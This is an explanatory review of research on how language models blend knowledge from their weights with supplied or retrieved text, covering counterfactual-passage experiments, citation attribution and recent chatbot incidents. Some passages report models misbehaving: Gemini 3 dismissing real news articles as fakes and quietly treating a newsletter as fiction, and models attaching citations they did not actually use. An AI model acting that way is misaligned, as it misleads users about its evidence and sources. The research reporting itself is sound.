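# How language models mix remembered knowledge with supplied text in one answer

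## What a model's training and its prompt each contribute to an answer

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its answers draw on two sources of information. Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what the model can state because training stored it in the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Some papers call it in-weight knowledge or prior knowledge. Context, or supplied text, is everything a user or program places in the model's input for one answer, including instructions, earlier messages, documents from a search, and results from tools.

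A model can name the capital of France from its training alone, but it needs supplied text to answer a question about last week's election, which happened after the model was trained. Many questions draw on both sources, and a single sentence of the answer can combine a name from the supplied text with a date learned in training.

### How facts get into the weights

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) treats this training as the main way a model acquires knowledge. For example, if "Paris" often follows "The capital of France is" in the training text, the algorithm reduces the prediction error by adjusting the weights to favour "Paris" in that position.

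Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small network on biographies of invented people so that they controlled every fact. They gave each person a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and location, and generated the biographies from sentence templates. The network first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its accuracy on individual people then stayed near zero for a long plateau, which grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the network was forming the attention patterns that recall depends on (attention carries information from one position in the text to another). It began to match names to attributes only after the plateau ended. When the researchers gave a new network the finished patterns, the plateau disappeared.

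Zucchet and colleagues summarise earlier studies as placing much of a model's stored knowledge in its feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table that takes in a representation of a name and returns facts about the person. That account may be too simple, since Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that a Copenhagen group could remove most neurons from the feed-forward layers it examined without changing the predictions much.

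The biography tests used sentence forms that the network had not seen for the person in question, so it could not rely on a remembered sentence and needed the fact in a form independent of any particular wording. Zucchet and colleagues reserve the word "knowledge" for information in this form, and they compare training to lossy compression. This independence from wording makes memory useful but also hard to trace. Next-token training does not reward keeping a record of which document a fact came from. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, add that facts are spread across billions of opaque parameters, where a specific fact is hard to inspect, verify or update.

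Models also recall some facts more reliably than others. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. A model may still answer when its weights hold nothing on the subject, and its false statement can look just like a true one. In the biography experiment, models began making overconfident predictions about people absent from the training data as soon as they began to acquire real knowledge.

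### What retrieval adds

A model's weights stay fixed after training until someone trains it again. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model information without changing its weights. A program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the context before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, trained a retriever to pick relevant ones, and passed these to BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters. The passage and the question were joined into one string. Replacing the collection updates what such a system can report, without retraining.

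The 2020 paper already had evidence that a model still draws on what it learned in training when it is given retrieved text. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy spans from the retrieved text would score zero on those questions.

Lewis and colleagues had their system write quiz clues about Hemingway, and its design let them calculate which passage carried the most weight for each token. A passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* dominated at the word "Sun", but after that no passage mattered much more than another. BART on its own, given only the opening "The Sun" and no passages, completed the title. The system therefore probably began the title because of the passage and completed it from knowledge stored in its weights.

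### One distribution over the next token

The reason the two sources blend so easily is visible in the formula for a single step of generation. At position $t$ of the answer, the model computes

$$p(y_t \mid c, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1};\ \theta)$$

where $y_t$ is the next token, $c$ the supplied text, $x$ the question, $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ the answer so far and $\theta$ the weights. (The question is part of the input too; researchers write it separately because they often want to vary $c$ alone.) The network produces one score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A sampling rule picks a token, the token joins the end of the input, and the calculation runs again.

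The formula does not separate into a term for memory and a term for context. The model uses its weights to process the context, and the context affects which stored associations come into play. The model produces a single list of probabilities, from which a single token is chosen. "Berlin" is the same vocabulary entry whether the network copied it from a passage or recalled it. A citation marker such as "[1]" also consists of tokens, drawn from the same kind of distribution as the rest of the sentence. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) called this entanglement a core issue for question answering, since it leaves unclear whether an answer comes from the supplied text.

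One can run the model a second time without the supplied text $c$. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) treats the resulting distribution, $p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1};\ \theta)$, as the model's prior knowledge. Comparing the two runs is much less informative when they agree than when they differ. Suppose "Berlin" has probability 0.98 without a passage about Germany and 0.99 with it. Although the passage barely changed the probability, the model may have recalled the name in the first run and taken it from the passage in the second.

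Researchers need evidence from outside the answer to tell whether a statement in it came from the model's training or its prompt. One method is ablation, which means removing part of the input or the model and measuring how the output changes. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property, such as the source of a statement, from the model's internal activations.

### The Boeing 717

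In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia articles into sentences that each stated a single fact, then gave models a few of these sentences and asked them to describe the topic. For the Boeing 717, the context contained four facts: the plane is a jet airliner, it has two engines, it is a twinjet, and it has two columns of seats. OpenAI's GPT-4o restated all four in smoother prose and added, from its training, that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers.

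| Fact in the answer | In the context? | In memory? | Where it could have come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet airliner | Yes | Almost certainly | Both |
| Two engines | Yes | Almost certainly | Both |
| Twinjet | Yes | Almost certainly | Both |
| Two columns of seats | Yes | Doubtful in this form | Probably the context only |
| Up to 117 passengers | No | Probably | Memory only, unless the model made it up |

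The first three rows are cases of knowledge overlap, in which the supplied text and the model's memory contain the same fact. The seating fact is the most likely to have come from the context alone, because it is an unusual way to describe a cabin, but this is a guess about what GPT-4o's weights contain. Checking it would require asking the model about the plane many times with no context. The links between facts also combine context and memory. GPT-4o wrote that having two engines *makes* the plane a twinjet, but the context listed these as separate facts, so the link came from what the model had learned about the word "twinjet".

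Tao and colleagues used a simpler, two-way rule. They classed each atomic sentence of an answer as contextual if an automated check found that the context entailed it, and as parametric otherwise. This rule is practical at scale, and they used it to estimate that roughly 30% of an answer comes from memory. But it counts every fact that is in both the context and the model's memory as contextual, and it counts invented claims as parametric until a separate fact check catches them. The overlap between context and memory is probably large. For five topics, the researchers compared what a model wrote with no context against the longest context they used, fifty sentences, and found the two highly consistent.

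### When sources disagree

When a model's training and its prompt supply the same information, it is hard to study what each contributes, because the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Much of the research instead examines cases where the two disagree. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts disagreements into three kinds, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses the same division for models that act as agents.

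- In a context-memory conflict, the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, a model from Meta, a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many the country had won, it answered "Two".
- In an inter-context conflict, passages within the supplied text contradict each other, for instance when one article predates a change of chief executive and another follows it.
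- In an intra-memory conflict, the weights themselves yield different answers to the same question in different wordings. Xu and colleagues trace this to inconsistencies in the training data.

Only conflicts between a model's weights and its prompt bear on how it mixes memory with supplied text. Xu and colleagues attribute these conflicts mainly to training data going out of date, as in the Argentina example, and to people planting false information where a retriever or a user will pick it up. They also note that whether a passage creates such a conflict depends on the model. A passage that contradicts one model's memory may agree with another's, or concern something a third never learned.

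Experimenters usually create a conflict between a model's training and its prompt with a counterfactual passage, a text altered to state something false. NQ-Swap, a dataset that Shi and colleagues used, contains documents that each answer a question, with the answer replaced by the name of a random other person or place. If the model gives the new name, it followed the text. This method makes it easy to tell which source the model used, but it is somewhat unrealistic. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in the documents that real retrieval systems return.

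### Attribution, support and truth

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives separate names to two meanings of "attribution" in this literature. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a statement, whether or not the source caused the model to make it. For example, if a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy fact sheet with that figure corroborates the answer even if the model never trained on the sheet. The sheet would equally corroborate the same answer from any other model.

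Contributive attribution identifies what caused the model to produce a statement. The test is counterfactual. It removes a document from the training data, retrains the model, and repeats the question. If the answer changes from "3,475 kilometers" to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed. A change to "3,475,000 meters" doesn't count, because the content is the same. Worledge and colleagues define this formally for training documents. In an appendix, they extend the definition to the prompt by considering what the model would have written without the passage.

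Training-data attribution looks for the training documents that influenced or match an output. Context attribution looks for the parts of the supplied text that led the model to produce a statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that it should return none of the text when the statement came from the model's memory.

People often confuse three separate questions about a statement: whether it is true, whether the supplied text supports it, and whether the supplied text caused the model to make it. The 717's passenger figure may well be true, even though nothing in the context supports it. If a model accurately repeats an error from a document, its statement is false but fully supported by the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a passage, so the passage causes a statement that it does not support.

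The hardest case to spot is a cited document that supports the answer but did not influence it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have used the document, or it may have answered from memory and then attached the nearest matching passage, which they call post-rationalization. The answer and the citation are the same either way. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

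Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether copied wording can change which source a model cites. A model with seven billion parameters named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the retrieved article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Its citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets built on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set from the wider web. The model did not cite those passages for those claims without the added words, so the added words caused the change. This is good evidence that some citations follow surface wording. It is weaker evidence about where the answers came from, since the Ledger article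 was still in the context and the model may also have learned the casting in training.

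## The view that models override the text they are given

Some researchers think a model will usually give the answer it learned in training, even when the supplied passage contradicts it. *GRIP* (2026) argues that models in RAG systems often answer as if they had not seen the retrieved evidence, and that the problem gets worse as models get larger.

*GRIP* attributes a model's tendency to override supplied text to the vectors of numbers with which it represents text internally. Much of the variation among these vectors lies along a few dominant directions, which tend to reflect features of the question. The evidence then has only a small effect on the answer, which the question has already largely determined. This would explain why a model overrides its sources, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does so.

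### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for these experiments in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. They then made counterfactual passages with a program that replaced every mention of the answer with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In one passage, which described the United States declaring war on Germany on April 6, 1917, the program changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

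The researchers tested T5, a text generator from Google, in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They first trained it further on either Natural Questions or NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, with one passage per question. They then took only the questions that T5 answered correctly from the unaltered passage and checked its answers after the swap. The version trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the version trained on NewsQA up to 75%. Even the Natural Questions version rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. The remaining answers matched neither, and most were wrong.

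To compare conditions, Longpre and colleagues defined a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers that repeat the original and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute. For the Natural Questions version, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set. It was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in that set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Much of the memory in this experiment therefore came from the question set that T5 had just practised on, and less of it from general knowledge.

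The best evidence that models override supplied text with remembered knowledge is the effect of model size. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 models got larger, with no sign of levelling off. For the largest models, it also rose on unfamiliar questions.

T5's training also strongly affected how often it ignored the passages. When the training passages often lacked the answer, T5 ignored passages more in the test. When they always contained it, the ratio fell almost to zero. Adding altered passages to the training set also cut the ratio, from 29.5% to 2.6% on training questions. T5 may have learned to ignore passages because its training rewarded answering from memory when the passages were often useless.

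The researchers also tested RoBERTa, which they trained to answer only by marking a span of the passage, so it could not answer from memory. It almost never gave the original answer after the swap. But on at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it now marked some other wrong span, so the swap had disturbed its reading.

Later papers sometimes misreport these results. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, writes that the models ignored the document about 47% of the time "across seven models". The 2021 paper gives no such average and describes no set of seven models. The nearest number in it is 47.5%, which is the share of answers T5 had invented in a sample of 40 that matched neither the original nor the substitute.

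### Would a careful reader have believed the passage?

The main objection to these experiments is that they swap a name but leave the rest of the passage unchanged. Jeripity Venkata argues that such a passage stays consistent with the original answer, which gives the model a sign that something is wrong. In the World War I passage, the date and the war still point to Germany. Another altered passage has Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, guarding the gates of heaven. A model that answers "Saint Peter" may be correcting an obvious error, as a person would. If so, the experiment is weak evidence of how models treat genuine documents. Models accept fluently written false passages much more often, which fits this objection.

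Longpre and colleagues had people grade the altered passages. The graders rated 84% of them fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. "Fluent" meant that the new name fitted grammatically, so a sentence could pass even if no one would believe it.

In a more informative test, the researchers deliberately made the text absurd by replacing answers with ones of the wrong type. One altered passage said that the United Nations guarded the gates of heaven. On familiar questions, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name replaced a date or number, which suggests that it was sensitive to absurd text, but it was more likely to repeat the nonsense when the original answer was also a name. On questions with unfamiliar answers, it seldom kept the original with any type of substitute, perhaps because it had no remembered answer to use. Implausibility probably explains some of the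 resistance to supplied text in the 2021 results, but T5 also accepted a good deal of text that a careful reader would reject.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) looked for better substitutes than a random entity of the same broad type and gave the model several passages at once. Between 2% and 15% memorization remained even after the researchers altered every passage.

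Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) removed the inconsistency in *MemoReason* by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers throughout the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics with invented ones. They used rules to keep events in order and make totals add up. All nine models they tested, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answer had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions repeated the fact from the real article.

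This supports the objection less than it first appears to, because a wholly invented article names nothing the model remembers and so leaves little for memory to override. Tighidet and colleagues came closer to testing a conflict between memory and text when they replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the articles became wholly fictitious. The models had the most trouble with passages that mixed familiar names with false facts about them. Either the models detected that these passages made no sense, or their memories of the familiar names interfered with reading. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

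### Real documents that correct a wrong memory

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used genuine documents instead of altered text. They first asked models questions without any document, then repeated the questions the models got wrong, this time with a document that contained the right answer. For example, one model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the correct answer, given in the document, was cholera.

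The models seldom repeated their earlier wrong answers. Depending on the question set, Llama 2 7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, Mistral 7B in 0.1% to 3.3%, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that the tendency of models to ignore retrieved documents is "not a significant practical problem". The models still made other errors. Llama 2 gave the correct answer 77% of the time on average and switched to a new wrong answer in about 21% of cases.

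Two of the question sets also appear in the 2021 study, but the experiments differ in more than the documents.

| | Longpre and colleagues | Kortukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before the conflict | Correct | Wrong |
| Passage | Genuine, with the answer swapped | Genuine and unaltered |
| Models | T5, trained further on the question set | Chat models, told to extract the answer from the context |
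| Old answer kept, Natural Questions | Up to 20% | 0.4–1.7% |
| Old answer kept, NewsQA | Up to 75% | 0.2–0.8% |

A wrong answer from memory is often close to a guess, and supplied text should override a guess more easily than a fact the model has seen many times. The instruction to extract the answer also pushed the chat models towards using the document. The low rates in the 2024 study therefore can't be attributed to realistic text alone. They do show that retrieval mostly works for one common use, correcting a model's mistakes, when the right document is in the context.

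The remaining failures were more common when the model's wrong answer from memory also appeared in the document, a pattern Kortukov and colleagues call parametric bias. For example, one document said that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Asked for the main performer, the model kept its old answer, Beyoncé. Across the six question sets, the wrong answer from memory appeared in the document in 5% to 28% of all Llama 2's cases, but in 33% to 88% of those where it kept that answer. When the old answer was present, the chance of keeping it rose by 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points for Llama 2 and by 2.1 to 10.0 for Mixtral.

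A document that mentions the old answer might just be harder to read, so the researchers also added the old answer themselves, after the document and behind the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, this raised the share of old answers that Llama 2 kept from 0.4% to 12.0%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it raised Mixtral's share from 6.2% to 16.1%. This is good evidence that a mention alone can make a model return to its remembered answer, since the added text was labeled as unrelated.

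Masking the old answer where it occurred in the document had a smaller effect, lowering the share of kept answers by at most 1.8 points. The models mostly switched to a different wrong answer instead of the right one. Some of these failures were probably ordinary misreading.

The effect of model size looks less worrying in these experiments than it did with T5. Kortukov and colleagues found signs that larger models may have less of this bias, and they cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues in which larger models changed their answers more readily.

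### The year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to a TechCrunch report, which BusinessGhana also ran as *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data ended in 2024, and it denied that the date was November 17, 2025. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results. The model called them AI-generated fakes and listed supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, the model found the same news itself, accepted the date and apologised.

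This was a real override, because the model rejected true evidence in its context. The episode also shows a drawback of the behaviour defended in the objection, since a model that discounts whatever seems implausible given what it remembers will catch some planted errors but also reject some real news. To a model whose training data stops in 2024, an article dated November 2025 can look as wrong as an American war on Taiwan in 1917.

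The model apparently gave more weight to pages from its own search than to the same news from a user. One conversation, known from Karpathy's account, can't establish this, because the search also returned additional pages. Dates are also an unusual case because a model has no clock and can only guess the date from its training data unless its prompt includes it.

Other users have described similar behaviour. In *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user sent the earlier Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of the day's date in March 2025, and the model called it "hypothetical". In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It then edited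 the newsletter for flow and clarity, so a reader of the edited version might not know that the model had treated the news as fiction.

### Denying the capture of Maduro

A few weeks later, ChatGPT made what looks like a similar error. On January 3, 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had done so, for its article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines had misled the user. Claude at first wrote that it had no information about such an event, but then searched the web and summarised the morning's news. Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources.

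WIRED attributed ChatGPT's answer to its training data, which ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the center's staff asked it the same question on January 5. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, however, reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that the error was gone within a couple of hours and that OpenAI had apparently patched it. On either account, ChatGPT probably had no news reports in its context when it denied the capture, so the only text that contradicted its memory was the user's question, which assumed the invasion had happened.

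ChatGPT's denial is therefore poor evidence that models override their sources, because ChatGPT most likely never fetched any. Gemini 3 did receive articles and dismissed them. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT's error by making it search more often, but more searching would not help a model that dismisses the articles it already has.

Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the capture, but its case is harder to classify. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model. Neither this explanation nor the wording of the denial shows whether that model had any current reports to read. A log of the searches and the pages they returned would show this.

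## The view that models defer to the text they are given

Many researchers hold the opposite view, that a model will usually repeat what is in a passage in its prompt, even when the passage is wrong and the model would have answered correctly without it. Some of their experiments also suggest that irrelevant text can stop a model from using its remembered knowledge.

### Fluent false passages

The name-swapping experiments left clues to the original answer in the text. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* by having a language model write each contrary passage from scratch. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4.

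1. They asked the model a question without any document and had it write out the background to its answer. Asked for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, a model might name Demis Hassabis and describe how he founded the company.
2. They picked a rival answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it.
3. They used a separate classifier to check that the background and the new passage each supported their answers.
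4. They showed the model its own background text and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question, since the model's memory was evidently not firm.

Each model then saw only the rival passage and had to choose between the remembered answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". The models mostly chose the rival answer.

Jeripity Venkata puts the rate at which models followed these passages at 96%. Xie and colleagues show the single-passage results only as a chart, and the nearest figures they print come from a test with two rival passages. In that test, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer 3.7% of the time on PopQA, a large set of questions built from the database Wikidata, excluding the few cases where it was uncertain. That would match a rate of 96%. The other seven models kept theirs 1.7% to 15.8% of the time. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several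 steps of reasoning, the rates ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for the small model Vicuna 7B. So 96% is about right for ChatGPT but too high for some of the others.

The result is also less alarming because some of the rival passages were true. When a model's remembered answer was wrong, the researchers used the correct answer as the rival. For example, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the rival passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Before the filtering steps, ChatGPT's remembered answers on PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right, so it was probably right to follow many of the passages.

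The prompt also told the models to answer from the supplied text, but that can't explain the whole result. With the same instruction, the models often kept their remembered answers when the researchers only swapped a name in the text. Xie and colleagues think this happened because the swapped text was incoherent.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families. When the models answered questions with a misleading passage, 59.6% of their answers repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in another way, and only 4.3% were correct. With the right passage, they answered 53.3% to 72.8% of these questions correctly. The false passages clearly lowered accuracy, though models this small may have had few of the answers in memory.

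### Evidence on both sides

Xie and colleagues also showed models the rival passage together with text that agreed with their memory. The models then tended to give the remembered answer. With two passages on each side, all eight models did so on more than half of the PopQA questions, ranging from 53.9% for Google's PaLM 2 to 75.7% for Vicuna 33B. With one passage on each side, the tendency was weaker, and ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B went against their memory more often than they followed it.

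The researchers call this confirmation bias. When they cut the rival passage down to a bare statement of its answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7% with the full passage. Cutting down the agreeing passage in the same way made almost no difference. Such a model may still be deferring to its context, since one of the passages supports its answer, and memory may only break the tie. Memory did not always do so reliably, as Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the agreeing text came first and 82.8% when the rival text came first.

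### How wrong a document can be

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied the size of the error in the document. They wrote over 1,200 questions about drug doses, recent news, Olympic records, years, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then multiplied most numerical answers in the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. For names they made slight, significant and comical changes, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

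| Model | Memory right, document wrong: followed the document | Memory wrong, document right: kept the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |

Only the two OpenAI models overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although Wu and colleagues' summary gives that figure for models in general. Claude Opus did so about half as often. The last column is consistent with Kortukov and colleagues' finding, from real documents, that models seldom keep a wrong answer when the document contains the right one.

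The models were less likely to follow the document when its errors were larger. In one example, GPT-4o's answer from memory was that agitated adults can take at most 20 mg of the drug olanzapine a day. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 mg (the correct dose) or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Confidence, measured as the probability the model gave to its answer when it had no document, had a similar effect. For every 10-point rise in confidence, the model's preference for the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, going from zero confidence to certainty would lower that preference by only 45 points, so a model can still follow the document when its confidence in its own answer is high.

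These rates probably overstate how often errors get through in practice. Wu and colleagues deliberately used far more wrong documents than a retriever would normally return. When they added four more documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o followed the wrong document 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%.

### Text that doesn't settle the question

A passage can interfere with a model's memory without contradicting it. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that a model could state a fact from memory. They then gave it a text that contradicted the fact, was unrelated to it, or supplied only half of what a new question required. In the last case, for example, the text might say that Z-man was born on Earth and the question might ask for the shape of Z-man's home planet, so the model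 had to remember that the Earth is spherical.

The six models did much worse on these two-part questions than when both facts were in the text. On questions about invented species, Llama 3.1 70B answered "unknown" 23.9% of the time with no text, 62.7% with half the relevant facts in the text, and less than 0.1% with all of them. The researchers read 200 cases in which Llama had been right without the text and wrong with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied only on the text and the answer options, and even wrote that it had too little information.

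Some of the correct answers Llama lost here were guesses. Without a text, it could infer that a "dogcat" resembles dogs and cats and then rule out the unlikely options. But the researchers saw the same suppression with real facts and unrelated text. On questions taken from Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 50.4% of the time when the text was irrelevant, although it had learned the answers and was prompted to use its own knowledge. When it was prompted to write out that knowledge first, the rate fell to 0.5%, so the irrelevant text had only kept the model from using facts it still had.

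Jeripity Venkata cites this study as showing that, in every domain tested, models disregard a trained answer in over 60% of cases when given any context. Cheng and colleagues give that figure only for scientific knowledge, and found that models recalled commonsense facts much better. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was a partial exception throughout. It answered "unknown" only 6.1% of the time when given irrelevant text. When the text directly contradicted what the models remembered, o1 relied on its memory more than the others, few of which kept the remembered answer more than 10% of the time.

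More recent evidence on irrelevant text is mixed. *IRB* (2026) tested questions built on a false premise and found that models did best when the retriever failed, because the text was so obviously unhelpful that they ignored it and detected the false premise from memory. When the retriever found the right text, they were more likely to attempt an answer, even if they could have rejected the question from memory. A passage on the right subject may therefore suppress the use of memory more than a plainly irrelevant one.

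### Newer models

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context compliance" for cases in which the retrieved text controls the answer despite conflicting with the model's prior knowledge. Measuring this directly would mean comparing the model's probabilities with and without the text, as Shi and colleagues did. The researchers worked with commercial models that do not expose these probabilities, so they measured accuracy, a less direct measure.

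The main test set, Epi-Scale, has 2,250 questions, each with a clean passage and an altered one. The alterations swap a name, shift a date, introduce a contradiction or add distracting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% with the clean passages and 63.0% with the altered ones. Three Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations scored 76.0% to 79.4% with the altered passages, but Gemini wrote the alterations, which may have made them harder for Gemini.

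The 22-point drop is hard to interpret as deference, because Gemini scored only 44.7% with no passage. Even the altered passages raised its score overall, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of these passages still contained other evidence for the right answer. Some of the drop must come from questions where Gemini had no correct memory to override.

The researchers designed a second test as a worst case. It used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about popular misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception as the only passage. Accuracy was 15.0%. The other 85% includes hedged answers and refusals, and the researchers did not ask the same questions without a passage, so 85% is not the rate of compliance with the passage.

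*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) did include that control. It tested models on 3,629 questions about news events, with and without passages that a model had written to support a false answer. The basic prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. On events from before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 still adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 79.9%. DeepSeek-V3 could answer only 749 of 1,825 of these questions without a passage, and it adopted the false answer on 91.6% of the rest. These figures imply that it also adopted the false answer on roughly 63% of the questions it could answer. This is stronger evidence of deference than the 2023 experiment, because the prompt told the model to favour its own knowledge.

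Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five reliably answered from memory. They used Xie and colleagues' question set and newer ones. When given a false passage, the models mostly followed it on every set except FaithEval, whose passages openly contradict common knowledge. The GPT and Claude models followed the false passages least often.

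Worked examples in a prompt can also mislead a model. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several examples that all followed a pseudoscientific rule, with wording that hinted the rule was, for instance, someone's personal theory. They then asked a question about the real world. Among answers that matched either reality or the false rule, 55.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 13.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's matched reality. For Qwen3 models without further training, this share fell slightly with size, from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite trend in T5, where larger models relied more on remembered knowledge.

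### When deference helps and when it does harm

Retrieval is useful for new facts largely because models defer to the text it supplies. On the news questions in *ClashEval*, GPT-4o was right 8.8% of the time without the article and 97.1% with it. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), which tests models on documents that change over time, found that no model averaged more than 35.4% from memory. When given the correct document, models also rejected false premises that they otherwise accepted. Deference is also useful for private facts, such as a company's internal records, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

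But a model with nothing in memory to check a passage against will accept a false one as readily as a true one. In Lai and Huang's test, GPT-5.1 adopted the planted answer 92.0% of the time for events after its training cutoff, more than twice its rate for older events. Retrieval also fails on subjects that models know well. Wu and colleagues mention Google's AI summaries that told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned satirical or mistaken pages.

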